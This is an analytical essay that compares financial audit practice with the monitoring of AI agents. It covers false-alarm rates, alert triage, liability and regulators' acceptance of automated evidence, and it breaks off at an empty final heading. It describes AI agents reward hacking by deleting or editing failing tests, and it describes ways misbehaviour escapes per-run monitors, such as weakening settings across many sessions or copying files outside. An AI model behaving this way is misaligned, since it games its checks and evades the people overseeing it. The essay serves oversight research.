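In the 2020 study, consistent rewards made auditors more sceptical overall, but not when false alarms were frequent and further investigation was less likely to find an error. The 2022 review by Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko reports a more encouraging finding from a 2021 paper on the same question, that consistent rewards can offset the damage from false alarms. The 2020 result is the better guide for a company whose tool raises many false alarms, because it shows the effect of rewards in that case separately. Such a company should probably fix the tool before it tries to motivate the staff.

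Rewards can also backfire. NC State (2021), the university of one of the researchers, describes experiments on "costly skepticism", in which an auditor rightly spent extra time investigating something but found no misstatement. Anyone who conscientiously answers a false alarm is in the same position. Auditors who were rewarded for this work treated the reward as an unexpectedly good result and became more cautious about putting it at risk. They became less sensitive to red flags and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones. Consistent rewards from a supervisor had the opposite effect. Praising staff for a fruitless investigation may therefore do more harm than good unless they can rely on being praised every time.

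Peecher, who studies how auditors detect fraud, told the University of Illinois that "there are costs to false positives" and that no auditor wants a reputation for crying wolf.

Who built the test also matters. Shipman (2025) reports an experiment in which Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby compared auditors who had developed a data test with auditors who had inherited one. The researchers recruited 173 practitioners, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. In each scenario, the test showed that most of a company's sales data fitted its accounts and industry trends, but one part did not, a sign of possible fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test were less likely to act on the warning, and Brazel called the difference "fairly dramatic". The researchers attribute it to a weaker sense of ownership. It helped to provide a short memo explaining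 how the test worked.

Reviewers of AI monitoring alerts will usually be in the weaker position. At a lab, the people answering alerts may not have trained the probe or written the monitor's instructions, and at a deployer that uses its vendor's monitor, nobody on staff built it.

### Ranking the alerts

If staff can review only some of the alerts, the order matters a great deal. In 2019, No and colleagues proposed a ranking method for auditors called Multidimensional Audit Data Selection. Software first searches all the transactions for anomalies. It then scores the anomalies by how likely they are to involve a serious misstatement, and auditors start with the highest scores. For example, a large payment that went to a new supplier and had no matching order might rank high, while one with only a slightly unusual date would rank low.

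In the million-run example, if a ranking put 80 of the 95 real alerts among the top 384, the same four reviewers would find 80 bad runs a day instead of three or four, with no change to the monitor.

Auditors may never review the alerts ranked lowest. If the ranking is based on payment size, alerts about an employee who steals small amounts will stay near the bottom, and auditors will keep finding evidence that the problems are in large payments.

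Letting an AI system choose which exceptions to follow up can also create legal trouble for an audit firm. Kipp and colleagues asked people eligible for jury service to judge auditors after an audit failure. The participants saw more negligence when an AI system had chosen the exceptions than when a person had. The verdicts were harshest when no audit standard covered the use of data analysis, according to a 2022 review by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues. A firm might therefore leave the selection to people, who are slower, even if the software would choose better.

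### How often AI monitors are wrong

Much of the published work on false alarms concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test. *hacktrace* (2026) compares detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of acceptable runs. The best caught 98% of the reward hacks, several others caught between 91% and 93%, and one that needed no training caught 68%. Hacks were harder to detect in tasks where the agent could edit the tests, and the detection rate of one detector, MultiMax, fell from 92% to 71% on these tasks.

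These are strong results, but a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about 10,000 false alerts a day in the million-run example. A lab would have to use a much stricter threshold or check the alerts some other way. A detector that catches 98% at a 1% false-alarm rate may catch far fewer at 0.01%.

Agents that fail honestly are an important source of false alarms. An agent that misunderstands a task and an agent that cheats may both write code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests whether three language models can tell the difference, and finds that a more capable monitor does better. The most capable of the three, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed the task itself on nine attempts out of ten, while the other two managed two and none. All three are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. However, the main criterion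 for success allowed a monitor to flag up to 20% of honest failures. If 100,000 of the lab's million daily runs failed honestly, that would permit 20,000 false alarms a day, twice the original load.

The evidence a monitor sees may matter as much as its ability. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the agent's transcript and the reported result, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model missed 65% of the real cases and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than chance. The transcript shows only what the agent tried. To tell whether an attempt affected the score, an investigator may also need the grading program's code and a record of how that program reached the result. A lab with a false-alarm problem might therefore gain more by giving its monitor another data source than by paying for a larger monitor.

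OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, with three false alarms for every two real catches. Reviewers could tolerate that ratio, but the ratio depends on how common cheating is. If 2% of the runs were hacks, the monitor would be wrongly flagging about 3% of the good runs. If one run in 10,000 were a hack, the same monitor would produce about 300 false alarms for each real catch.

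Deployers report heavy loads as well. According to figures from the security vendor Intezer in The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related security alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. Of the alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. A security team that handled 100 such alerts in February would have had 785 in June, about 46 of them genuine. Intezer has an interest in showing that security teams need help, and these alerts cover AI-related activity in general, not just misbehaving agents. But even if alerts grew half as fast, few teams could have hired quickly enough to keep up.

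### Using models to sort the alerts

Labs have mostly dealt with this by putting more models between the monitor and the reviewers. In the million-run example, suppose a second model examines all 10,094 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 98% of the false ones. About 285 alerts remain, which take people 24 hours to review instead of 841. But the second model misses nine or ten bad runs a day, on top of the five the monitor had already missed.

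Automated first review of alerts appears to work well enough to keep the human workload small. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of runs over five months. That is about seven a day, and many came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. One person could handle them even at an hour each. Auditing departments never had a cheap way to get a first opinion on every exception, so their experience probably overstates how far alert volume will hold back the labs.

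It is harder to find out what the models discard. Tarre reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor missed. Losses can also add up across OpenAI's four current automated stages. If each stage forwarded 95% of the real problems it received, 81% would reach a person, and if each forwarded 90%, 66% would.

A lab can check a random sample of what the models discard, but this is slow when problems are rare. In the example, the second model dismisses about 9,800 alerts a day, of which nine or ten are real. A reviewer who reread 100 of them a day, a full day's work, would find a mistake about once every ten days. The first monitor never flagged five bad runs, which are mixed in with some 990,000 others, and the same reviewer would need more than five years to find one. OpenAI's listed checks include audits of current internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents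 and simulated attacks. Rarity doesn't slow the tests, because the testers know in advance which runs are bad.

A model's verdict can also influence the person who reviews the case. The SecurityLab article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), published in Russian, reports that security analysts who had seen an AI system's verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without the hint. One figure from the trade press is weak evidence, but a lab could easily guard against the effect by hiding the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own.

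Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a model judging one run at a time will miss failures that appear only when someone compares many runs. An agent might weaken a different security setting in each of 20 sessions, with a plausible reason every time. A sorting model could dismiss all 20 alerts as minor, and no reviewer would see them together. Stein and colleagues also found that simply giving an investigating agent all the runs does not scale to large collections.

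### When the monitor blocks the wrong person

A false alarm that goes to a reviewer takes five minutes of the lab's time. If the monitor instead blocks the activity, a false alarm stops the user's work, and the user may not find out why.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a monitor stops 0.1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 500 such actions overnight has a 39% chance of being stopped at least once, and its user may find in the morning that it stopped at 11 p.m. To cut that chance to 1%, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.002%.

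Wrongful refusals also affect some users more than others. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse 0.05% of harmless requests, which would be 5,000 out of 10 million. Because the classifiers look for dangerous biology and chemistry, a vaccine researcher is much more likely to be refused than someone planning a holiday. If all 5,000 mistakes fell on the 1% of requests that concerned biology, the classifiers would refuse one in 20 of those. A researcher might then switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which would improve the lab's safety record without better protecting the public.

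A lab can reduce the harm from false alarms by letting the user overrule the monitor, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and Codex for some stopped actions. The user then becomes the reviewer and faces the same temptation to dismiss alerts as the auditors in the experiments. Anthropic's paid testers, for instance, let most of the dangerous commands through. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that human approval, though common, isn't always advisable when a company runs thousands of agents.

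Complaints from blocked users give a lab a steady reason to loosen its monitor, while the bad runs the monitor misses seldom produce complaints. An appeal process would help correct both kinds of mistake, because each successful appeal gives the lab a labelled false alarm, which it can use to reduce false alarms without simply raising the threshold.

### What labs and deployers will probably do

False alarms are unlikely to stop labs from monitoring, because models will close most of the alerts. How many alerts people review will depend more on how many reviewers a lab employs than on how often its agents misbehave. If a lab's traffic grows tenfold and its human reviews stay level, its agents or its monitor may have improved, or someone may have raised a threshold. Alert counts alone can't show which of these happened, but labs will publish those counts more readily than estimates of what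 they miss.

Labs will loosen blocking monitors fastest where paying customers run long tasks and cannot override a block. They will accept more wrongful blocks for weapons and serious hacking, where a single missed case could be very harmful.

Many deployers that set up their own monitors will send the alerts to security teams that already get too many. Within a few months, those teams will silence the noisiest rules or let a model close most of the alerts. Companies without a security team will often leave the alerts in a log. Monitors that block actions automatically will be easier to keep because they need few reviewers, but only if they rarely interrupt legitimate work. An outsider can judge whether a deployer's monitoring is real by asking how many of last month's alerts a person opened, and how many of those led to a change.

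## What auditors and the organisations they watch gain or lose

Someone who reads an alert may have to correct the accounts, delay a product or call the police, and if they don't, a court may later ask why. Anyone deciding whether to monitor therefore has to consider what the monitor might find as well as what it costs. A company, its external auditor and its internal auditor have different reasons to want or avoid those findings.

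### Little help with the audit bill

When an external auditor relies on a company's tests of its own controls, it does fewer tests itself, which can lower the company's bill. But auditors rely on only part of this work. In KPMG's 2025 survey, 77% of 130 respondents said their external auditor relied on half or less of their testing of business-process controls, such as payment approvals, and 42% put the share at a fifth or less. The median answer was therefore between a fifth and a half, or about a third if it lay in the middle of that range. Auditors relied somewhat more on IT testing, with 36% of respondents saying their auditor used over half of it, compared with 23% for business processes.

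Ninety percent of companies could not put a figure on their savings in audit fees, and the 13 that could reported an average of 11%. Two years earlier the average was 16% among 19 companies, but these groups are too small to show a trend. On an audit fee of $3 million, 11% would be $330,000 a year. That saving comes from all the company testing the auditor relied on, whether automated or manual. Automating a test adds to it only if the auditor then relies on more of the company's testing, which few finance directors could promise in a budget request.

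Companies do want their auditors to rely more on their testing, and 38% named this as an aim of their SOX programme. To get this, 39% used the auditor's templates or similar ones, and 35% changed their sample sizes to suit the auditor. A company that has arranged its testing this way has a reason to keep testing samples in the form its auditor already accepts.

Managers may also dislike what a monitor finds. A material weakness is a fault in the controls serious enough that a major error could reach the accounts, and it leads the external auditor to issue an adverse opinion on those controls. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* (2020), a working paper, cites research that links adverse opinions to higher turnover among senior managers. Bad management could cause both the weakness and the departures, so this doesn't prove that anyone lost a job because of the finding, but a manager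 might reasonably worry about that happening.

Managers can benefit from a finding if it reaches them early enough. The SOX 404 assessment describes controls as they stand at the end of the financial year, so a manager who learns of a weakness in March has months to repair it, while one who learns of it from the external auditor in December may not have enough time. Continuous monitoring is therefore most useful to managers who expect to fix what it finds.

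### Hourly billing and fixed methods

External auditors may be slow to automate because their firms sell hours and would lose income by saving them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026) gives an example from tax work. Sergio de la Fe, a partner at the accounting firm RSM, said that reports that took 20 hours might take 10 with generative AI. At $170 an hour, the median rate in an AICPA survey, the bill would fall from $3,400 to $1,700. If the firm charged a fixed $3,400 instead, it would keep the whole saving until the client asked for a discount.

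Austin, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) interviewed company managers, the partners who audited them, and regulators for *The Data Analytics Journey*, and found growing tension over fees. Terry College of Business' *Accounting's big bet on data analytics* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study. It reports that clients hoped for lower fees because audits were becoming more efficient, but auditors thought cuts unlikely, given what they were spending on technology and training. Deloitte alone reported investing more than $650 million.

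Auditors have a good reason to automate if they can resist fee cuts, and some evidence suggests that they can. The 2022 review by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues describes interviews with 14 people who led the automation of routine tasks at the four largest accounting firms. The interviewees reported rapid adoption, large gains in efficiency and no direct effect on audit fees. They may have overstated the gains because they were describing their own projects, but they had less reason to misreport the fees.

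Competition also pushes firms towards new tools. Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues (2020) examined 109 audits in Norway and found that auditors used more data analysis where the client had recently put the audit out to tender. A firm that promises a modern audit to win a client then has to deliver it. Overall use was fairly limited, and advanced methods were rare.

Hourly billing also can't explain why internal auditors were slow to adopt continuous auditing, which was mainly a tool for them. Internal audit departments don't bill their employers by the hour, and they would usually welcome the time saved. Billing may have delayed automation at some accounting firms, but it explains at most a small part of the slow adoption overall.

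Fixed methods probably matter more, because a large firm applies one audit method to thousands of clients, and a new technique has to fit that method before most teams can use it. Krieger, Drews and Velte (2021), in *Explaining the (Non-) Adoption of Advanced Data Analytics in Auditing*, interviewed experts to trace how firms adopt such techniques. They emphasise the firm's technical skills, especially those within audit teams. A technically able team can suggest where a tool would help and later use it. Without such people, a central department may build tools that audit teams didn't ask for.

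This theory is built from interviews and doesn't measure how much each factor slows adoption. But it suggests that a firm could change its pricing and still automate slowly if its audit teams lacked the skills.

### What jurors make of automated audits

Auditors also fear that new tools will make them easier to sue. If software examined every transaction and the audit still missed a fraud, a jury might decide that the auditor should have caught it.

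*The effects of the internal control opinion* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown and Sanderson, 2022) tested this fear on 800 people eligible for jury service. Each read the transcript of an invented trial in which an investor sued an auditor for missing a serious error in a shipping company's revenue. In half the transcripts the auditor had tested a sample of transactions, and in the other half software had examined all of them. The auditor had also given the company's controls either a clean opinion or an adverse one.

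In *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion*, the earlier version of the study, 35% of participants found the auditor negligent. The testing method made no difference overall. After a clean opinion on the controls, jurors rated an auditor who used sampling about 6 points guiltier, on a 100-point scale, than one who used full testing. After an adverse opinion, they rated the auditor who used full testing about 5 points guiltier, a gap the researchers treated as no difference. Over a quarter of participants misremembered either the testing method or the opinion, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

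So the fear looks exaggerated about using software at all, but it has more basis when people leave the software's findings to another machine. In the experiment described earlier (Olvera, Kipp and colleagues, 2020, *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*), jurors judged auditors more harshly if AI had chosen which exceptions to follow up, and they thought the failure was easier to foresee and more clearly the auditor's doing.

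Fear of liability may also help explain why external auditors rely so little on their clients' testing. *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?* (2021) provides evidence that relying on a client's internal auditors can increase the external auditor's litigation risk when the client has many locations, even if the internal auditors are competent and objective. An external auditor who repeats the work may be safer in court and can charge the client, who then pays for both sets of tests.

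Auditors can be cautious without having read these experiments. In one case described by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, drones cut the time for an inventory count from 681 hours to 19 and reduced the error rate from 0.15% to 0.03%. Audit firms still hesitated to be the first to use them because regulators had given no guidance.

### When internal auditors run the system

An internal auditor can lose independence by building a monitor that other teams come to rely on. Suppose an audit department writes a daily check for duplicate payments. The payments team finds it reliable and stops doing its own weekly review, so the auditors' check becomes the company's main safeguard against duplicates. When the auditors next audit payments, they have to judge a control that they designed and operate. If it has missed $400,000 in duplicates, they have to report their own failure.

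The usual remedy is to hand the check to management and then audit it, which turns continuous auditing into continuous monitoring. Auditors then lose some control over the rules, and the payments team, which gains the tool, might later loosen them. Alternatively, the audit department can keep both jobs, with different people running the check and auditing it.

Dereck Barr-Pulliam tested the second arrangement in an experiment that he describes for the Wisconsin School of Business. He recruited 188 internal auditors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each read about a divisional vice president who could earn an annual bonus by manipulating the accounts. Some read that auditors checked the division continuously, and others read that they checked it periodically. Barr-Pulliam also varied whether the same auditors or a separate group advised management, such as by helping with new systems.

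The auditors thought manipulation least likely, and were more willing to report it, when checks were continuous and the roles were separate. The effect on reporting was greater when the vice president had changed real operations, for instance by cutting spending, than when the manipulation was in an estimate, such as how many customers would fail to pay.

These auditors predicted what they would do in an imagined case, where reporting a vice president carried no risk to their careers. The experiment still supports separating the roles as a precaution, which a company can do without buying anything, though it may be impractical in a department of three people.

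Austin and colleagues found that external auditors were using data analysis to offer clients insights into their businesses, and that regulators worried this would impair the auditors' independence. If a client values an auditor mainly for business advice, the auditor may be slower to deliver bad news.

An AI lab's safety team is in the same position as those internal auditors when it builds a monitor, runs it and reports how well it works. The engineers who train models may drop other checks because the monitor exists, just as the payments team dropped its weekly review. A separate group that tests the monitor and reports to the board would reduce the conflict of interest, although its members would still work for the lab.

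### Knowing and failing to act

Before a company monitors an activity, it can truthfully say that it didn't know what was happening. Once monitoring starts, each alert has a date, and often the name of the person who closed it. If harm follows, the people affected can argue that the company knew of the danger and had time to prevent it. Whether an alert creates a legal duty depends on local law and the relationship between the parties, but it can make it easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable and that somebody chose not to act.

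Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have studied AI tools that check scans. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What the jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
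| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses problems | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

These figures give a rough estimate of when a monitor adds to legal risk. Let *x* be the share of harmful errors that the monitor had flagged and a person had dismissed. With a monitor, the average chance of losing is 75*x* + 50(1 − *x*) percent, compared with 56% without one. The monitor therefore makes the remaining cases harder to defend, on average, if *x* is more than about 24%. It might still reduce the total number of lawsuits by preventing many of the errors.

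Reviewers may be blamed less for wrongly dismissing an alert if they examined the case before seeing it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors in which the AI had again found the bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. Hiding the model's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own could therefore also help a lab in court.

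The effect also occurs outside AI. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* cites a 2010 study by Reffett in which mock jurors were harsher on auditors who had identified a risk of fraud than on auditors who had not noticed one and so had not investigated. When Reffett showed the same people several cases side by side, they were more lenient towards auditors who had investigated. Real jurors, however, see only one case, in which the audit has already failed.

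A company could respond to this by monitoring less, keeping fewer records, or having lawyers supervise its reviews in the hope of keeping them out of court. Laws have reduced this temptation in some fields, as they have for aviation safety data. Not looking is also risky, because a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have looked, and more than half of the jurors blamed the radiologist who had no AI.

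### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A group of lawsuits against OpenAI now depends on this kind of knowledge. On 10 February 2026, according to police, an 18-year-old shot two relatives at home and then killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says OpenAI first flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not alert the police.

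Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI on 2 September, alleging that it knew the shooter was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The suits also allege that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to call the police. OpenAI denies the allegations (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). There are 37 claims in total, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

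British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety team members who wanted to contact the police. According to Bot Mutiny, the suit bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

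If OpenAI had not monitored these conversations, the plaintiffs could still have claimed that it should have, but they could not have pointed to a flag from eight months before the attack or alleged that staff disagreed about how to respond to it.

A flag on an attacker's account doesn't settle whether the attack was foreseeable. Suppose a lab's staff escalate 5,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and two of those users go on to attack someone. If the lab reported all 5,000, police would receive 4,998 reports about people who would have hurt nobody, some of them novelists or frightened teenagers. If it reported none, it would have two records that look damning after the attacks, and a jury would see only those two.

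These suits concern a person's conduct, but an ignored alert about an AI agent could be used in much the same way. If a monitor warned that a coding agent was copying files to an outside server and a reviewer closed the alert, a customer whose data leaked would want to see the record of that. Deployers are exposed too. When OpenAI's monitor stops a task in Codex and an employee chooses to continue, the employee has dismissed a warning, and their employer may have to explain that decision.

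### Labs that monitor themselves

A lab that finds a serious problem in its own model may have to retrain it, restrict it or release it late. Suppose two labs plan to release similar models in the same month. Each has a monitor with a 20% chance of finding a problem that takes two months to fix, and each month of delay costs a lab $100 million in sales to the other, so running the monitor costs a lab an expected $40 million. If both labs run their monitors, each expects to gain as much from the other's delays as it loses from its own. If only one does, it expects to lose $40 million in sales to its competitor. A lab can therefore believe that everyone should monitor thoroughly and still be tempted to monitor a little less than its rival.

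Labs do sometimes accept delays, as OpenAI did when it paused training for two weeks. But that pause followed the Hugging Face incident, when carrying on would also have been damaging. A better test would be a delay that a lab imposed because of a private alert, with no outside victim and nobody else aware of the problem, but outsiders rarely hear of such cases.

Automation may also make self-monitoring look more independent than it is. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, Libby and Witz (2024) ran two experiments and found that an apparent conflict of interest raised jurors' judgements of an audit firm's liability less when AI carried out the procedures. The jurors trusted the process more because a machine seemed objective. An AI lab that monitors itself chooses the monitor, writes its instructions, sets its threshold and decides who reads the alerts,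 and a conflict of interest could affect any of those choices.

Outside evaluators can correct some of this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders test their monitoring in 2026. The value of such a test depends heavily on its terms. An evaluator paid by the lab, like an external auditor, needs the client's goodwill to be hired again. Refusing payment removes only part of this problem, because the lab still decides whether to let the evaluator back in.

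An evaluator who sees only one monitoring system can't vouch for the training runs that another system covers. The lab has a fair reason to remove some details from a published report, since a description of an unpatched flaw would help an attacker. But it could also remove embarrassing findings. Readers can judge that risk better if the evaluator is free to say how much the lab removed and whether the missing material would change the conclusions.

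### Why labs may want to know anyway

The comparison with auditing can make labs look more reluctant to deploy monitors than they are, because agents that misbehave often damage the lab's own work. Suppose a lab's agents make 1,000 code changes a day and cheat in 10 of them, for example by deleting a failing test. If engineers discover each bad change weeks later and spend five hours on it, the cheating takes up 50 hours of their time a day. A monitor that catches eight of the 10 saves 40 hours. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the good changes, reviewers get about 10 false alarms a day, which take less than two hours in total at 10 minutes each.

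The lab gets that saving immediately. Cheating during training is worse for the lab, because the next model may learn to cheat more. A lab that wants useful models therefore has to find this behaviour even without outside oversight. Auditors seldom had such a strong argument for monitoring, because a duplicate payment loses money once but doesn't make the accounting system more likely to produce others.

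This motive is strongest for common problems that staff can fix quietly. It is weaker for rare problems that would mainly hurt outsiders, and weakest for findings that would delay an important release or must be reported to the police or a regulator. A lab could therefore have excellent monitoring for deleted tests but try much less hard to find out whether its model helps customers deceive other people.

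### What these incentives predict

Labs will keep monitoring their own agents closely, with or without a law, because they use the results. They will be slower to look for problems that create an obligation to someone else. Where they do look, the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits will push them towards written rules on when to contact the police, since a fixed rule is easier to defend than an executive's decision. Those rules will probably lead to more reports about harmless people, because a lab is less likely to face a large lawsuit for making an unnecessary report than for failing to make a necessary one.

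Some labs will also limit what their staff write down about alerts, or route the most serious alerts through lawyers. Outsiders may then see fewer recorded incidents. To tell whether the drop reflects a real improvement, they could ask how often managers overruled a safety team's recommendation in the past year, and whether anyone outside the product teams can stop a release.

Deployers will get little outside reward for monitoring. A company that can't measure how much it saves on its audit fee by testing its controls is unlikely to measure how much it saves by watching its agents. Most deployers will add their own monitoring to the lab's only where an agent can directly lose them money. Cautious legal departments may advise against storing alerts that nobody has time to read. Oversight will improve if a company responds by hiring reviewers, but many will find it cheaper to switch off the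 alerts.

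## Whether regulators and inspectors accept automated evidence

A regulator can slow the spread of a tool without forbidding it. Inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, pick some of a firm's finished audits and report the faults they find. If an auditor used software to test all 200,000 payments instead of a sample of 25, an inspector who trained on samples may decide whether that was good enough. AI companies will soon have outside reviewers too, because six have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026.

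### Four positions a rule can take

| Position | What it means for the user of a tool | Example in auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The rule doesn't mention the tool | Counting stock with drones, when regulators had given no guidance on it |
| Permitting | The user may choose the tool | International standards on assessing risk |
| Guiding | The regulator explains how to use or document the tool acceptably | UK guidance on AI in audits |
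| Requiring | The user must have the tool | No US, UK or international standard requires external auditors to use continuous auditing |

SOX 404 requires management to assess the company's controls but lets it choose how to test them. An AI law can likewise require a lab to monitor its models without specifying whether software checks every session or a person reads 200 sessions a quarter.

### Why silence can deter use

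When a rule doesn't address automated evidence, an auditor has to guess whether an inspector will accept it. Suppose software would save a firm $20,000 on an audit that has a 10% chance of being inspected. An inspector is 30 percentage points more likely to find fault with the software test than with a sample. If a bad finding costs the firm $1 million in extra work and lost clients, the added risk costs 10% × 30% × $1 million, or $30,000 on average. That is more than the software saves, so the firm keeps sampling. If guidance cut the extra chance of a bad finding to 10 percentage points, the added risk would cost $10,000 and the firm would switch to the software.

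The first firm to try a tool bears most of this risk, while its competitors can wait and learn from its inspection. Each firm therefore has a reason to let another go first, as the audit firms did with drones.

External auditors can also pass their caution on to clients, many of whom test their controls with the auditor's templates. An inspector's expectations of one audit firm can therefore affect how thousands of companies test their controls.

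### How outside reviewers rate automated audits

Auditors have some grounds for this caution. In *Auditing with data and analytics*, Emett, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with audit partners and managers who had reviewed other auditors' work for the AICPA or for their own firms. The participants averaged 17 years of experience in the first experiment and 24 in the second.

In the first experiment, half the participants reviewed an imaginary audit that used a traditional approach, and half reviewed one that used data analytics. The researchers kept the statistical conclusions and the level of assurance the same, so neither approach was objectively better. Both versions included sampling, because auditors who use analytics often still sample the exceptions the software finds.

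The reviewers rated the procedure's quality, its ability to detect errors and its effect on legal risk. They judged the audit with analytics to be lower in quality. Emett and colleagues attribute this to an "effort heuristic", meaning that the reviewers judged the audit by how much work seemed to go into it and thought the analytics took less effort. In a Journal of Accountancy interview, *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020), the researchers said the reviewers apparently gave no credit for the effort the firm had spent building the tools.

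The second experiment tested a remedy. Before the review, each participant read one of two speeches, neither of which mentioned analytics. One stressed the importance of effort, and reviewers who read it again rated the analytics lower. The other argued that audit quality depends on how well auditors do the work, and that some laborious procedures add little. Reviewers who read that speech rated the two approaches about equally.

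The remedy is easy to apply, but the experiment tested it only on a hypothetical audit, soon after participants had read the speech. An inspector with a real audit file and a manager to satisfy might return to old habits within weeks. The participants also weren't PCAOB inspectors, who may be stricter or better trained in analytics. Still, people like the participants review many audits, and 24 years of experience didn't prevent the bias.

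Kaplan acknowledged in the interview that reviewers have reason to look for effort, because effort usually leads to better work. Effort becomes a poor guide to quality only when software does the work. In *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion and Use of Audit Data*, mock jurors instead took analytics as a sign of a better audit. An experienced colleague may therefore judge an auditor who uses analytics more harshly than a jury would.

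Emett advised firms that, for now, they have to use analytics to do a better audit than before, not just the same quality of audit more cheaply, or expect resistance. That removes much of the financial reason for buying the software. The researchers also doubted that new standards were the best remedy and preferred training. If they are right, a regulator could rewrite its rules to permit a tool and see little change until it also retrained its inspectors.

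### What the audit rules say now

The PCAOB amended its rules in 2024 to cover "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audit under the amended rules covers 2026 and will finish in early 2027.

The PCAOB wanted to reduce the chance that an auditor who uses such software signs off on the accounts without enough evidence, more than it wanted to promote the software. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) puts more emphasis on controls over information technology and on whether the data is detailed enough to be relevant. The SEC, the securities regulator that had to approve the amendments, had received only six comment letters, and the writers generally supported the effort.

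Paragraph .10A of the amendments was meant to clarify the rules, but it created new doubts. It covers information that a company gets from outside and passes to its auditor electronically, such as a bank statement in a spreadsheet. Someone at the company could have changed a figure before passing it on. The PCAOB explained when it adopted the amendments that the auditor can test either whether anyone has modified the information or the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

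A year later, less than five months before the start date, the Center for Audit Quality's *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) asked for a delay to this paragraph, which the Center considered too unclear to apply successfully. The PCAOB responded with a policy statement in September and worked examples in October, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). The start date stayed the same. In about 15 months, auditors had gone from a general rule to a specific one they found unclear, and then to guidance, so a firm deciding on software during that time had good reason to wait.

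International standards mostly permit automated tools. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the standards that auditors follow in most countries outside the US. The explanatory text of its risk standard, ISA 315 (revised in 2019), describes how auditors may use automated tools on large volumes of data, for instance to recalculate or reconcile figures. In its 2022 draft of a new standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, the board also acknowledged the tools but did not require them.

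The UK has gone further in issuing guidance. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, published its first guidance on AI in audits on 26 June 2025, alongside a review of how the six largest firms certify new tools. The guidance contains a worked example of a hypothetical AI tool and principles for documenting real ones. Under it, how far an auditor must be able to explain a tool depends on the tool's purpose. The guidance is also meant to prevent excessive paperwork. This matters because auditors will go back to sampling if a tool takes more work to justify than it saves.

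The FRC added no new requirements, so an auditor can comply without using AI. But the guidance covers both tools from outside suppliers and tools a firm builds itself, which may help smaller firms that can't afford to develop their own.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) also describes a change in UK inspection, with more emphasis on each firm's overall system for managing quality, supported by targeted inspections of individual audits. This could help firms adopt automated tools. A firm that can defend its central approval process has to persuade far fewer people than one that has to defend a tool in 50 separate inspections, any of which could involve a sceptical inspector.

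### Whether use rose afterwards

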